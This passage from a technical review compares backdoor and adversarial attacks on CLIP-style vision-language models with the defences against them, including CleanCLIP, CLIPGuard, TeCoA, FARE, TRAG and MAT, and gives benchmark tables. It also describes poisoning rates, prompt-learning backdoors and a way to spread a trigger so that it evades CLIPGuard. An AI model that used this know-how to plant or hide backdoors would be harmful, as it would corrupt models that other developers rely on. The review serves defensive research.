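Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model and controls its fine-tuning, as when someone publishes a poisoned copy of CLIP for others to download. They argue that the same pairs could poison another developer's training, but those pairs make up 0.3% of the data, 30 times the share Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor.

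A different attack, also called *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024), hides a backdoor in prompt learning, which adapts CLIP by training the vectors placed around class names instead of the whole model. It succeeded more than 99% of the time in most tests on 11 datasets. The attacker again needs full knowledge of CLIP, as Bai and colleagues concede in the supplement. In comparisons of defences, "BadCLIP" usually refers to the attack by Liang and colleagues.

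Its successor, *BadCLIP++* (2026), lost less of its effectiveness than the other attacks under every fine-tuning defence in the comparison. The paper also covers ALBEF, for which few results exist. Four standard triggers succeeded in 27% to 43% of cases on ALBEF but almost never worked on CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder, so the near-certain success in other tests depends on the set-up.

Repair methods have also improved. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) probes a suspect encoder with adversarial changes to images and uses the results to repair it, without knowing the trigger or its target. Changes across the whole image tend to expose spread-out triggers, and changes to a small area tend to expose patches. GARD reduced the success rates of six attacks to below 1% on each of two CLIP image encoders.

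### Removing the trigger when a picture arrives

A defender can also leave the model poisoned and clean each incoming picture. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes CLIPGuard, a method for defenders who can get a model's embeddings but cannot see its weights. CLIPGuard masks one cell of a grid at a time and measures how far the picture's embedding moves. It outlines objects in the most sensitive cells, paints over each with plausible background, and checks how much the embedding and its match with the predicted texts change. If the change is large, it keeps the repainted version.

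To test CLIPGuard, researchers fine-tuned CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder on poisoned pictures. The table shows their results for Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP on STL-10, a dataset with ten categories. CleanerCLIP, PAR and ABD are defences that need more access to the model than CLIPGuard does.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | BadCLIP's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.60% | 98.23% |
| CleanCLIP | 81.56% | 53.35% |
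| PAR | 81.56% | 30.40% |
| ABD | 73.77% | 27.23% |
| CleanerCLIP | 81.14% | 19.87% |
| CLIPGuard | 81.67% | 3.34% |

CleanCLIP does better here than in Liang and colleagues' test, where BadCLIP still succeeded 89.6% of the time after CleanCLIP was applied. The two tests have little in common. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy poisoned 10% of the training pictures, a thousand times the share in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor test. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, uses 0.5%.

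The results on CLIPGuard's second test dataset are similar but raise doubts. The dataset is labelled ImageNet but is a subset with ten easily distinguished categories. The undefended BadCLIP model is only 58.60% accurate on it, exactly the figure that Liang and colleagues reported for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. BadCLIP's success rates against CleanerCLIP and PAR are also identical on the two datasets to two decimal places. These coincidences suggest that some figures come from another experiment or a copying error, so CLIPGuard's lead needs an independent test.

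CLIPGuard lowers accuracy on STL-10 by about seven points, probably because it sometimes covers part of the object. It should work best against small patches. An attacker who knew about it could spread the trigger evenly across the image, so that masking any one cell barely changes the embedding. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report only 6.2% success for a faint overlay on the whole picture, but they did not test a trigger optimised to evade CLIPGuard.

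### Who can use which defence?

| Defence | When it acts | What the defender needs | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | During training | Control of training | The defence, in one small test |
| SafeCLIP | During training | Control of training | The training method, by assumption |
| Semantic Shield | During training | Control of training and a language model | Neither the model nor its settings |
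| CleanCLIP | After training | Weights and about 100,000 clean pairs | The defence, in BadCLIP's case |
| CLIPGuard | When a picture arrives | Image and text embeddings | Nothing about the defence |

CleanCLIP shows why the last column matters. In its first tests, it cut the success rate of ordinary backdoors to between 0.1% and 11%, but it then largely failed against a trigger that others had designed to survive fine-tuning. The other defences have not been tested against a comparable attack, so their low attack success rates are weaker evidence than they seem.

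The threats a defender can address also depend on their access to the model. SafeCLIP can be used by a company that trains its own model, but not by someone who downloads a poisoned copy. CleanCLIP helps that person only if the fine-tuning pairs are clean, and Bansal and colleagues assumed that their copy of Conceptual Captions was clean. Someone who uses CLIP through a hosted service can only inspect or alter the pictures they submit.

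Targeted poisoning leaves users of a finished model with even fewer options. The chosen picture carries no trigger for CLIPGuard to find. The one repair Yang and colleagues cite is to fine-tune the model on a clean dataset as large as the original training set.

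## How far does adversarial training of the image encoder protect CLIP?

Adversarial fine-tuning gives CLIP partial protection. In a 2026 comparison with a perturbation limit of 2/255, the best method raised a ViT-B/32 model's accuracy on attacked images from 0.35% to 35.09%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 65.60% to 59.60%. The protection is weaker against larger changes to the image and for categories that differ only in fine detail.

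### Defending categories the defender has never seen

The defender of an ordinary image classifier knows its categories, but users of CLIP write their own. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, state the defender's goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

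This is the min-max formula for adversarial training with an added average over tasks 𝒯. Each task has its own images and category sentences. The attacker knows the task and the correct answer, while the defender must choose the weights θ without knowing either. Nobody can compute an average over unknown tasks, so researchers fine-tune CLIP on one labelled dataset, usually ImageNet, and attack it on others.

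Ordinary adversarial training teaches the encoder to assign attacked images to a fixed list of numbered categories, without using the meaning of the category names. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences, explains that this breaks the match between images and texts that zero-shot classification depends on. The methods below all try to make the image encoder robust while keeping that match, and they leave the text encoder unchanged.

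Adversarial fine-tuning takes much less compute than adversarial training from scratch. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) estimate that two passes through ImageNet with ten-step PGD take about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

### TeCoA: matching attacked images to class sentences

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. It minimises

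$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x+\delta,\,T_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(s(x+\delta,\,T_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here T_y is the sentence for the correct category, and the sum covers the sentences for all K training categories (1,000 for ImageNet). Mao and colleagues report that their approach improved robustness by an average of over 31 percentage points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

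TeCoA trains CLIP to match an image better with the correct sentence than with the other training sentences, but its loss does not depend on any other text. Suppose the dog photograph was taken in a muddy park, and the original CLIP matched it better with "a muddy park" than with "a tidy kitchen". Fine-tuning can reverse that order without raising the loss, because neither phrase is among the training sentences.

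Schlarmann and colleagues point out this problem and also note that TeCoA can stretch or shrink image embeddings arbitrarily, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. This doesn't matter for classification or search, but it can harm large vision-language models, which use the embedding without scaling it to a standard length.

### FARE: matching attacked images to their original embeddings

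Schlarmann and colleagues therefore removed the texts from the objective. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where f_0 is the original image encoder, which stays fixed, and f_θ is the one in training. PGD looks for the permitted change that moves the new embedding furthest from the original embedding of the unaltered image. Training then pulls it back. FARE needs no labels, so any collection of images would do, but its developers used ImageNet to allow a comparison with TeCoA.

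If this loss reached zero, the new encoder would treat every permitted version of an image as the original CLIP treats the unaltered one. It would preserve the image's match with every text, but also any mistakes the original CLIP makes. TeCoA can correct mistakes on its training categories because it learns from their labels.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small movement of the embedding can change its cosine with any text T only slightly:

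$$\big|\cos(f_\theta(x),g(T))-\cos(f_0(x),g(T))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\rVert_2}{\max\big(\lVert f_\theta(x)\rVert_2,\lVert f_0(x)\rVert_2\big)}$$

In the earlier example, the dog sentence led the cat sentence by 0.03. To guarantee that it stays ahead, each cosine must change by less than 0.015, so the embedding must move by less than 0.75% of its length. In practice, embeddings move much further. Cui and colleagues scaled the embeddings to length 1 and measured the average squared distance between FARE's embeddings and the originals. It was 0.161 on unaltered images and 0.194 on attacked ones, which correspond to rotations of about 23 and 25 degrees. For TeCoA, the rotations were about 39 and 40 degrees.

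The theorem therefore explains what FARE aims for but guarantees little about the encoders it produces. A five-degree rotation changed the classification from dog to cat only because it was in the most harmful direction. FARE can still classify many images correctly after much larger rotations, presumably because most of the movement hardly affects how the candidate sentences compare.

Schlarmann and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using CLIP's large ViT-L/14 encoder. They used the same two AutoAttack attacks as Cui and colleagues, with 100 steps each. "Unseen" in the table means the average of the 13 other datasets.

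| Method and training budget | ImageNet, unaltered | Unseen, unaltered | ImageNet at 2/255 | Unseen at 2/255 | Unseen at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 52.4% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

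When trained at 2/255, TeCoA was 16 points more robust than FARE on ImageNet but only half a point more robust on unseen datasets. Most of the robustness it gained from ImageNet's labels did not carry over to other categories. FARE was seven points more accurate on unaltered images from those datasets.

A larger training budget improves robustness but reduces clean accuracy. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255 increased FARE's accuracy on unseen data under the stronger attack from 20.5% to 32.4%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 67.0% to 61.1%.

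### PMG-AFT: using the original model's predictions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, see TeCoA's loss of accuracy as overfitting. They found that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights further from the original CLIP than ordinary fine-tuning does. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,D\big(p_\theta(x')\,\Vert\,p_0(x')\big)+\beta\,D\big(p_\theta(x')\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

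Here x′ is the attacked image, p_θ and p_0 are the class probabilities from the new and original encoders, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weights α and β are both 1. The α term keeps the new encoder's predictions on the attacked image close to the original encoder's predictions on the same image. The β term keeps the new encoder's predictions on the attacked image close to its predictions on the unaltered version.

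Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 categories, and tested it on 16 datasets with perturbations of up to 1/255. TeCoA alone reached 46.99% accuracy on unaltered images and 26.96% under a ten-step PGD attack. Adding the α term raised these to 58.28% and 28.44%. Adding the β term as well raised accuracy under attack to 32.04% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 55.72%.

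The α term uses the original encoder's output on the altered image as its reference. When fine-tuning begins, the two encoders are identical, so an image altered to mislead one also misleads the other, and the term rewards the wrong prediction. FARE avoids this by using the original encoder's output on the unaltered image.

Much of PMG-AFT's measured robustness also disappeared under a stronger attack. Under the standard version of AutoAttack, still at 1/255, its accuracy was 17.91% and TeCoA's was 10.33%. The PGD attack in this test was unusually weak, leaving undefended CLIP with 17.38% accuracy, compared with 2.4% in Fu and Zhang's test on other datasets.

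A later test by Zhang, Huang and colleagues reversed one of the findings. They also fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, but PMG-AFT was less accurate than TeCoA on unaltered images from unseen datasets (37.42% against 43.08%).

### TRAG: protecting some directions more than others

FARE and PMG-AFT both keep the new encoder close to the original, but they measure closeness differently. Cui and colleagues compared the two approaches by looking at Δr, the movement from the original embedding of the unaltered image to the new embedding of the attacked one, with both scaled to length 1. Matching embeddings, as FARE does, penalises ‖Δr‖², which treats every direction alike. Matching predictions instead gives a penalty of approximately

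$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\big[(t_i-t_j)\cdot\Delta r\big]^2$$

for small movements. Here p_i is the original CLIP's probability for sentence i, and t_i is that sentence's embedding. The expression in square brackets is the change in the lead of one sentence over another. If the original CLIP gives "dog" 95% and "cat" 5%, the product of their probabilities is 0.0475. For two sentences with 0.1% each, it is 0.000001. Prediction matching therefore concentrates on a few comparisons that matter for the image at hand and gives almost no weight to the rest. It also ignores every text outside the training list.

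Textual Response-Aware Guidance (TRAG), the method that Cui and colleagues propose, tries to cover more texts while still favouring directions that affect meaning:

1. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet category names, TRAG calculates how the text embedding moves when the vectors representing its words change slightly.
2. It builds a matrix W_j for each name j that penalises image movement along those directions, in proportion to how strongly the text embedding responds.
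3. For each training image, it averages the 1,000 matrices into one matrix M_x, giving more weight to names that the original CLIP matches with the image.
4. It adds this penalty to TeCoA's loss, with a weight λ of 15:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}+\lambda\,\Delta r^{\top}M_x\,\Delta r$$

Small changes to the word vectors stand in for related texts that the list doesn't contain. This is an assumption, since a slightly changed vector usually matches no real word. TRAG calculates the matrices once, in about six minutes. Fine-tuning then takes 4.1 hours on two consumer graphics cards, about as long as with TeCoA.

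### The comparison at 2/255

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with each method and tested it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets, using the same attacks as in their test of undefended CLIP. The last column is calculated from their figures for ImageNet and for all 16 datasets.

| Method | Unaltered, all 16 | Attacked, all 16 | Attacked, ImageNet | Attacked, other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
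| Original CLIP | 65.60% | 0.35% | 0.27% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 49.20% | 26.33% | 23.25% | 26.5% |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.57% | 29.32% | 38.72% | 28.7% |
| FARE | 57.09% | 29.34% | 23.80% | 29.7% |
| QT-AFT | 56.07% | 29.86% | 24.41% | 30.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08% | 31.99% | 32.13% | 32.0% |
| AGFT | 56.35% | 33.60% | 32.77% | 33.7% |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% | 41.48% | 34.7% |

TGA-ZSR preserves the original CLIP's link between a category's text and regions of the image. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) introduces QT-AFT, which combines FARE's objective with detailed image captions. AGFT trains on the original model's softened predictions instead of fixed labels.

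High robustness on ImageNet is again a poor guide to robustness on other data. TGA-ZSR was 15 points more robust than FARE on ImageNet but one point less robust on the other datasets. TRAG's lead over AGFT shrank from almost nine points on ImageNet to one point on the other datasets. On unaltered images, TRAG raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 61.89% to 71.16% but lowered its average accuracy on the other datasets by seven points.

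TeCoA's result may understate what its objective can achieve, because Cui and colleagues used each method's own training recipe. As Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen note, the original TeCoA recipe used only two PGD steps, and Schlarmann and colleagues obtained better results with ten steps and other changes. With ViT-L/14 at 2/255, TeCoA was five points less robust than FARE in Cui and colleagues' tests, but Schlarmann and colleagues found the two about equally robust on unseen data.

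TRAG's new penalty seems to account for only a small part of its lead over FARE. When Cui and colleagues replaced the penalty with plain embedding matching and kept the rest of the training unchanged, the model reached 58.69% accuracy on unaltered images and 34.44% under attack. So combining TeCoA's loss with FARE's aim, under a good training recipe, achieves nearly the same result as TRAG. Assigning TRAG's matrices to the wrong category names lowered robust accuracy by only 0.33 points, so there is little evidence that the exact directions matter.

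Even TRAG loses many correct answers. On the 15 unseen datasets, it kept 46.26% of the original CLIP's correct predictions when the images were attacked, compared with 39.70% for FARE and 34.50% for TeCoA. TRAG did better with a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, averaging 70.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.54% under attack across all 16 datasets.

The defences also help when CLIP searches for captions that match an image. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder on Conceptual Captions, then tested caption retrieval on Flickr30K. Under 20-step PGD at 2/255, a correct caption came first for 58.7% of images with TRAG, 52.5% with FARE and 45.0% with TeCoA, compared with 0.3% for undefended CLIP. On unaltered images, TRAG reached 81.1%, close to the original CLIP's 82.6%.

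More varied training texts did not make classification more robust, however. The TRAG model fine-tuned on captions had a robust accuracy of 35.05% on the 16 classification datasets, compared with 39.08% for the same encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet. ImageNet is one of the 16 datasets, which raises the second figure but is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Larger changes and finer distinctions

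Robustness falls quickly as the budget grows, even when the defender trains for the larger budget. Cui and colleagues trained a separate ViT-B/32 model for each budget and attacked it at that budget. Each cell in the next table gives average accuracy on unaltered images, then on attacked images.

| Budget | TeCoA | FARE | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 56.31% / 38.43% | 61.90% / 38.66% | 63.66% / 44.39% |
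| 2/255 | 49.20% / 26.33% | 57.09% / 29.34% | 59.60% / 35.09% |
| 3/255 | 42.87% / 18.87% | 52.46% / 22.80% | 56.35% / 28.12% |
| 4/255 | 37.45% / 13.95% | 47.74% / 17.88% | 54.55% / 22.18% |

TRAG classifies fewer than a quarter of attacked images correctly at 4/255, the usual budget for testing ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy is even lower when a model is trained for a smaller budget than the attacker uses. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained several models at 1/255 and attacked them at 4/255, and the best averaged 8.65% accuracy on unseen datasets.

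Averages also hide large differences between datasets. The table gives some of TRAG's results at 2/255.

| Dataset | Original CLIP, unaltered | TRAG, unaltered | TRAG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (ten common objects) | 97.28% | 95.69% | 80.99% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.71% | 87.49% | 67.11% |
| Food101 | 83.51% | 62.78% | 19.87% |
| Flowers102 | 66.15% | 49.93% | 19.01% |
| Stanford Cars | 58.62% | 45.29% | 11.40% |
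| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 43.72% | 22.80% | 11.24% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 19.17% | 13.47% | 3.45% |

Adversarial training of the image encoder gives CLIP useful protection when it sorts pictures into cats, ships and lorries, but little when it identifies car models. Car models differ in small details, which a small change to the pixels can probably imitate or hide more easily than the shape of a ship.

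The category sentences may add to the problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues found in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) that using a text encoder's embeddings directly as training targets gave poor results, because the embeddings of different categories were too similar. Their method spreads the embeddings apart before training. The sentences for two car models differ even less than those for a dog and a ship.

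EuroSAT has ten categories, so 11.24% is close to random guessing. Even without an attack, fine-tuning halves the accuracy on its satellite images, which look very different from most ImageNet pictures.

A model can also look robust because it ignores the image. PCAM, a dataset of tissue images, has only two categories, and a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50% with or without an attack. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on unaltered PCAM images and 50.2% under attack at 2/255. Because these scores are no better than always giving the same answer, they are not evidence that the model can recognise tumours.

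### Adversarial prompt tuning

A defender can also leave both encoders unchanged and train only a small addition to their input, called a prompt. A visual prompt adds learned values to the image or to the encoder's sequence of image patches. A text prompt adds learned word vectors around the category name. The defender trains both kinds with the min-max formula, but θ now covers only the prompt, which leaves far less to train and store.

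Mao and colleagues found that visual prompts worked better than fine-tuning when training used no text, but worse when it used TeCoA's text guidance. Wang and colleagues found that, under ten-step PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT reached 31.95% robust accuracy with fine-tuning but only 22.74% with visual prompts. Accuracy on unaltered images was 55.71% with fine-tuning and 36.03% with visual prompts.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, point out that earlier visual prompts needed a large dataset, such as all of ImageNet, to become robust on new tasks. Their method instead learns from a few examples per category.

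Text prompts leave the image unchanged but remain sensitive to wording. According to *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024), the developers of APT, an early method, found that robustness varied considerably with the text prompt, so they trained the prompt on attacked images. The paper criticises APT for ignoring unaltered images during training and doing little to prevent overfitting.

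### Does protection for one sentence cover another?

TeCoA trains against attacks on a single sentence per category, such as "a photo of a dog". If those attacks depend on that wording, the encoder may remain vulnerable when a user describes a dog differently. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested part of this idea on six animal categories from ImageNet. They used PGD to lower each image's cosine similarity to the standard sentence, then measured how well the image matched longer descriptions written by a language model. The attack lowered similarity to the standard sentence for every image, but lowered the match with the descriptions for only 64.8%. With a measure that also compares separate crops of the image, the match fell for 28.6%.

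These figures show that an attack on one sentence often leaves other descriptions of the same category intact, but they do not measure how often CLIP would still classify the image correctly, because an attack can also succeed by raising the score of a wrong category. The result for crops may be due as much to the cropping as to the descriptions.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues then developed a "semantic-ensemble" attack that lowers the image's average cosine with several descriptions T_1 to T_M of its category:

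$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(T_m)\big)$$

Like SGA, this attack pushes the image away from the centre of the text embeddings. SAFT, the defence proposed with it, trains on the attacked images. One version asks a language model what each category looks like and keeps the five descriptions closest to the category name. This removes many irrelevant or false descriptions. SAFT otherwise uses TGA-ZSR's loss, so comparing the two shows what the descriptions add.

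After fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, SAFT averaged 35.35% accuracy on 15 unseen datasets under 100-step PGD at 1/255, compared with 31.50% for TGA-ZSR. Its lead was smaller under AutoAttack, at 30.06% to 28.89%. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, SAFT reached 30.82% under PGD, slightly below TeCoA's 31.29% and PMG-AFT's 32.78%. But it was much more accurate on unaltered images, at 63.14% compared with 53.58% for TeCoA and 54.99% for PMG-AFT.

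Zhang, Huang and colleagues also report that SAFT leads FARE by ten points with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, but this result is doubtful. SAFT's reported accuracy on three of the datasets is identical to two decimal places with and without an attack, which suggests a copying error.

The clearest evidence on wording is a test of TGA-ZSR and SAFT with 13 sentence templates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, in which changing the template lowered each method's robust accuracy by at most about three points. TGA-ZSR had trained with only one of the templates, "This is a photo of a" followed by the category name. Its robust accuracy was 46.78% with that template and between 43.62% and 46.82% with the other 12, which included "a sketch of a" and "a tattoo of the". SAFT was more robust overall, scoring 53.19% with the same template and between 49.99% and 53.39% with the others.

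Robustness learned with one sentence therefore largely carries over to simple changes of wording. But all 13 templates contain the category's name, so the test does not cover searches that leave it out, such as "a barking animal".

It is also unclear whether SAFT's advantage comes from using several descriptions. On Tiny-ImageNet and the three datasets above, its average robust accuracy was 50.26% with one description per category, 43.87% with three, 53.21% with five and 45.11% with ten. TGA-ZSR's average on the same four datasets was 47.06%, higher than SAFT's in five of the ten settings tested. If the descriptions helped mainly by covering more meanings, robustness should not rise and fall so sharply as more are added.

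A direct test would run the ensemble attack on encoders trained with TeCoA, FARE and TRAG, and classify the images with descriptions that omit the category's name. Zhang, Huang and colleagues used the attack only to train SAFT, so they did not show that it breaks the earlier defences.

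## Can the text side and joint attacks be defended?

Training on altered text as well as altered images makes CLIP, ALBEF and BLIP much harder to mislead, but a strong joint attack still overturns between a third and two thirds of the correct answers the defended models give on unaltered data. The main methods are MMCoA and MAT, which train on captions with a replaced word, and LEAF, which trains on captions with a changed letter.

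### What image-only training leaves open

TeCoA, FARE and TRAG give the image encoder some protection but leave CLIP's text encoder unchanged, so a reworded caption moves the text embedding as far as it did before. This makes the text the easier target. Cui and colleagues tested this on Flickr30K, scoring caption retrieval by the average of R@1 and R@10. Their TRAG model scored 89.2% on unaltered data and 73.7% under an image attack. BERT-Attack, which changes only the text, lowered the score to 54.2%, and independent attacks on both inputs lowered it to 35.4%.

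The same test gave 61.8% under Co-Attack, higher than under the text attack alone. Co-Attack alters both the image and the text, so the model should not have done better against it. The two attacks may have used different settings, or Co-Attack's search may have worked poorly against a defended encoder.

### MMCoA: pairing each attacked input with a clean one

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders with a method they call MMCoA. It minimises

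$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}(I',T)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}(I,T')$$

where I and T are the original image and category sentence, and I′ and T′ are the attacked versions. Each term is a softmax loss like TeCoA's. The first term matches attacked images with clean sentences, and the second matches clean images with attacked sentences.

Zhou and colleagues considered two simpler pairings. Matching each attacked input with its own original would not link images to texts, and they argued that matching attacked images with attacked sentences would give the encoders no useful guidance.

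They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 model on ImageNet and tested it there, with an image budget of 1/255 and one replaced token in the sentence.

| Training | Unaltered | Image attack | Text attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| MMCoA | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Undefended CLIP did slightly better under both attacks together than under the image attack alone, perhaps because the two attacks run independently and can partly cancel each other out.

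Under the joint attack, MMCoA's lead over TeCoA shrank from 18 points on ImageNet to an average of 1.4 points on 14 other datasets (21.9% against 20.5%). Against the text attack alone, none of the methods made CLIP significantly more robust on those datasets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on clean text may be the better choice when the new categories differ greatly from ImageNet's. The training sentences all follow one template, "This is a photo of a" plus a category name, so the text encoder may have learned only which substitutes BERT-Attack generates for ImageNet's 1,000 names.

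There is also a trade-off between the text and image halves of the loss. On ImageNet, adding the image half to the text half raised accuracy under the image attack from 3.1% to 46.6% but lowered accuracy under the text attack from 50.8% to 41.3%.

The text results may have little relevance to classification, where an attacker can rarely edit the category sentences. BERT-Attack also mostly replaced the category name, which may leave a sentence that describes something else. The damage grew with the number of categories. Undefended CLIP's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, but from 59.2% to 13.7% on ImageNet. With ten very different categories, a sentence with a wrong name may still fit the picture better than the other nine.

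Retrieval is a more natural setting because people write captions and queries. On COCO, under Co-Attack at 2/255, MMCoA ranked a correct caption first for 13.2% of images, compared with 10.9% for TeCoA and 3.9% for undefended CLIP. When captions were used to find images, MMCoA and TeCoA both scored 7.4%.

### MAT's training loop

Waseda and colleagues designed their method, MAT (multimodal adversarial training), for captions. For CLIP, it repeats three steps on batches of 128 image-text pairs:

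1. BERT-Attack replaces one word in each caption, choosing among ten candidates per position. It looks for the replacement that most lowers the caption's cosine with the unaltered image.
2. With the altered caption fixed, PGD takes two steps of 1/255 that lower the image's cosine with it.
3. The program computes CLIP's contrastive loss on the altered images and captions, and updates both encoders to reduce it.

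In symbols, the attack finds

$$T'=\arg\min_{\tilde T}\cos\big(f(I),g(\tilde T)\big),\qquad I'=\arg\min_{\lVert\tilde I-I\rVert_\infty\le 2/255}\cos\big(f(\tilde I),g(T')\big)$$

with at most one changed word in T̃, and training then minimises L_CLIP(I′, T′) over the weights of both encoders. For ALBEF and BLIP, the text step is the same, but the image step raises the model's own contrastive and matching losses, and training lowers those losses.

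MAT therefore matches attacked images with attacked captions, the pairing that Zhou and colleagues rejected. This works in practice, probably because the training data still pairs each altered image with its own altered caption.

The order of the attacks hardly matters. Altering the image first gave 36.3% for caption retrieval under SGA, compared with 37.5% for altering the text first. Returning to the text for another replacement gave 38.1% but took 59% longer.

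### How much joint training gains

Waseda and colleagues tested the models with SGA, which pushes an image away from all its captions at once. They limited the attack to image changes of 2/255 and one replaced word. The adapted TeCoA in their experiments trains both encoders on captions but attacks only the images. Each cell below gives the share of images for which a correct caption ranked first, on unaltered data and then under SGA.

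| Training | CLIP, Flickr30K | ALBEF, Flickr30K | CLIP, COCO | BLIP, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1% / 0.6% | 89.5% / 2.5% | 66.6% / 0.1% | 72.9% / 1.2% |
| FARE | 75.9% / 27.1% | not reported | 45.2% / 9.1% | not reported |
| Adapted TeCoA | 83.1% / 27.5% | 85.4% / 35.5% | 58.0% / 9.6% | 64.6% / 20.2% |
| MAT | 84.6% / 36.4% | 82.0% / 47.1% | 55.8% / 17.7% | 66.9% / 31.3% |
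| MAT with extra human captions | 85.7% / 45.6% | 85.8% / 52.9% | 58.9% / 21.3% | 71.0% / 35.6% |

On Flickr30K, MAT raises CLIP's result under SGA from 0.6% to 36.4%, nine points above either image-only defence, but lowers its result on unaltered data from 92.1% to 84.6%. FARE is at a disadvantage here because it trains only the image encoder and uses no captions, whereas the other methods train on the retrieval task itself, so the adapted TeCoA is a fairer comparison for MAT.

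Separate tests of each attack on Flickr30K show that MAT's gain over TeCoA, which trains only against image attacks, comes from better resistance to word changes. Under PGD on the image alone, CLIP scored 77.7% with TeCoA and 77.4% with MAT. Under BERT-Attack alone, it scored 64.7% with TeCoA and 72.2% with MAT. But CLIP fine-tuned with no defence scored 75.4% under BERT-Attack. MAT loses fewer points to the attack than the undefended model does, but it starts from a lower score, so someone who expects only altered text would do better without it.

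The paper gives slightly different figures for the same MAT model in different places (84.6% and 83.7% on unaltered data, 36.4% and 37.5% under SGA), so differences of about one point mean little. Its table of design choices also swaps the caption and image retrieval headings used in the main results. The figures here follow the main results.

Image-only training still works better on some tasks. One is captioning attacked pictures, where BLIP receives no text that an attacker could alter. FARE reached a CIDEr score of 77.8 on this task, compared with 74.4 for MAT and 35.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. Waseda and colleagues also tested visual grounding, in which ALBEF must locate the object that a phrase describes. MAT was more accurate than the adapted TeCoA on two of the three test sets, but slightly less accurate on the third (44.2% against 44.8%).

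### What the loop costs

MAT's first two steps attack each pair separately, although the training loss compares every image with every caption in the batch. Waseda and colleagues also timed a version that maximises the full CLIP loss. It took 460.7 seconds per training step, compared with 8.79 for MAT, because BERT-Attack has to try many words and each trial involves comparisons with the rest of the batch. The 5,000 steps used for Flickr30K would take almost 27 days instead of about 12 hours. Waseda and colleagues report no accuracy for the slow version, so we don't know how much robustness MAT loses by attacking pairs separately.

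The table gives the cost of several other versions for CLIP on Flickr30K.

| Training | PGD steps | Text changes | Seconds per step | Unaltered | Under SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | None | 1.13 | 92.1% | 0.6% |
| FARE | 10 | None | 7.81 | 75.9% | 27.1% |
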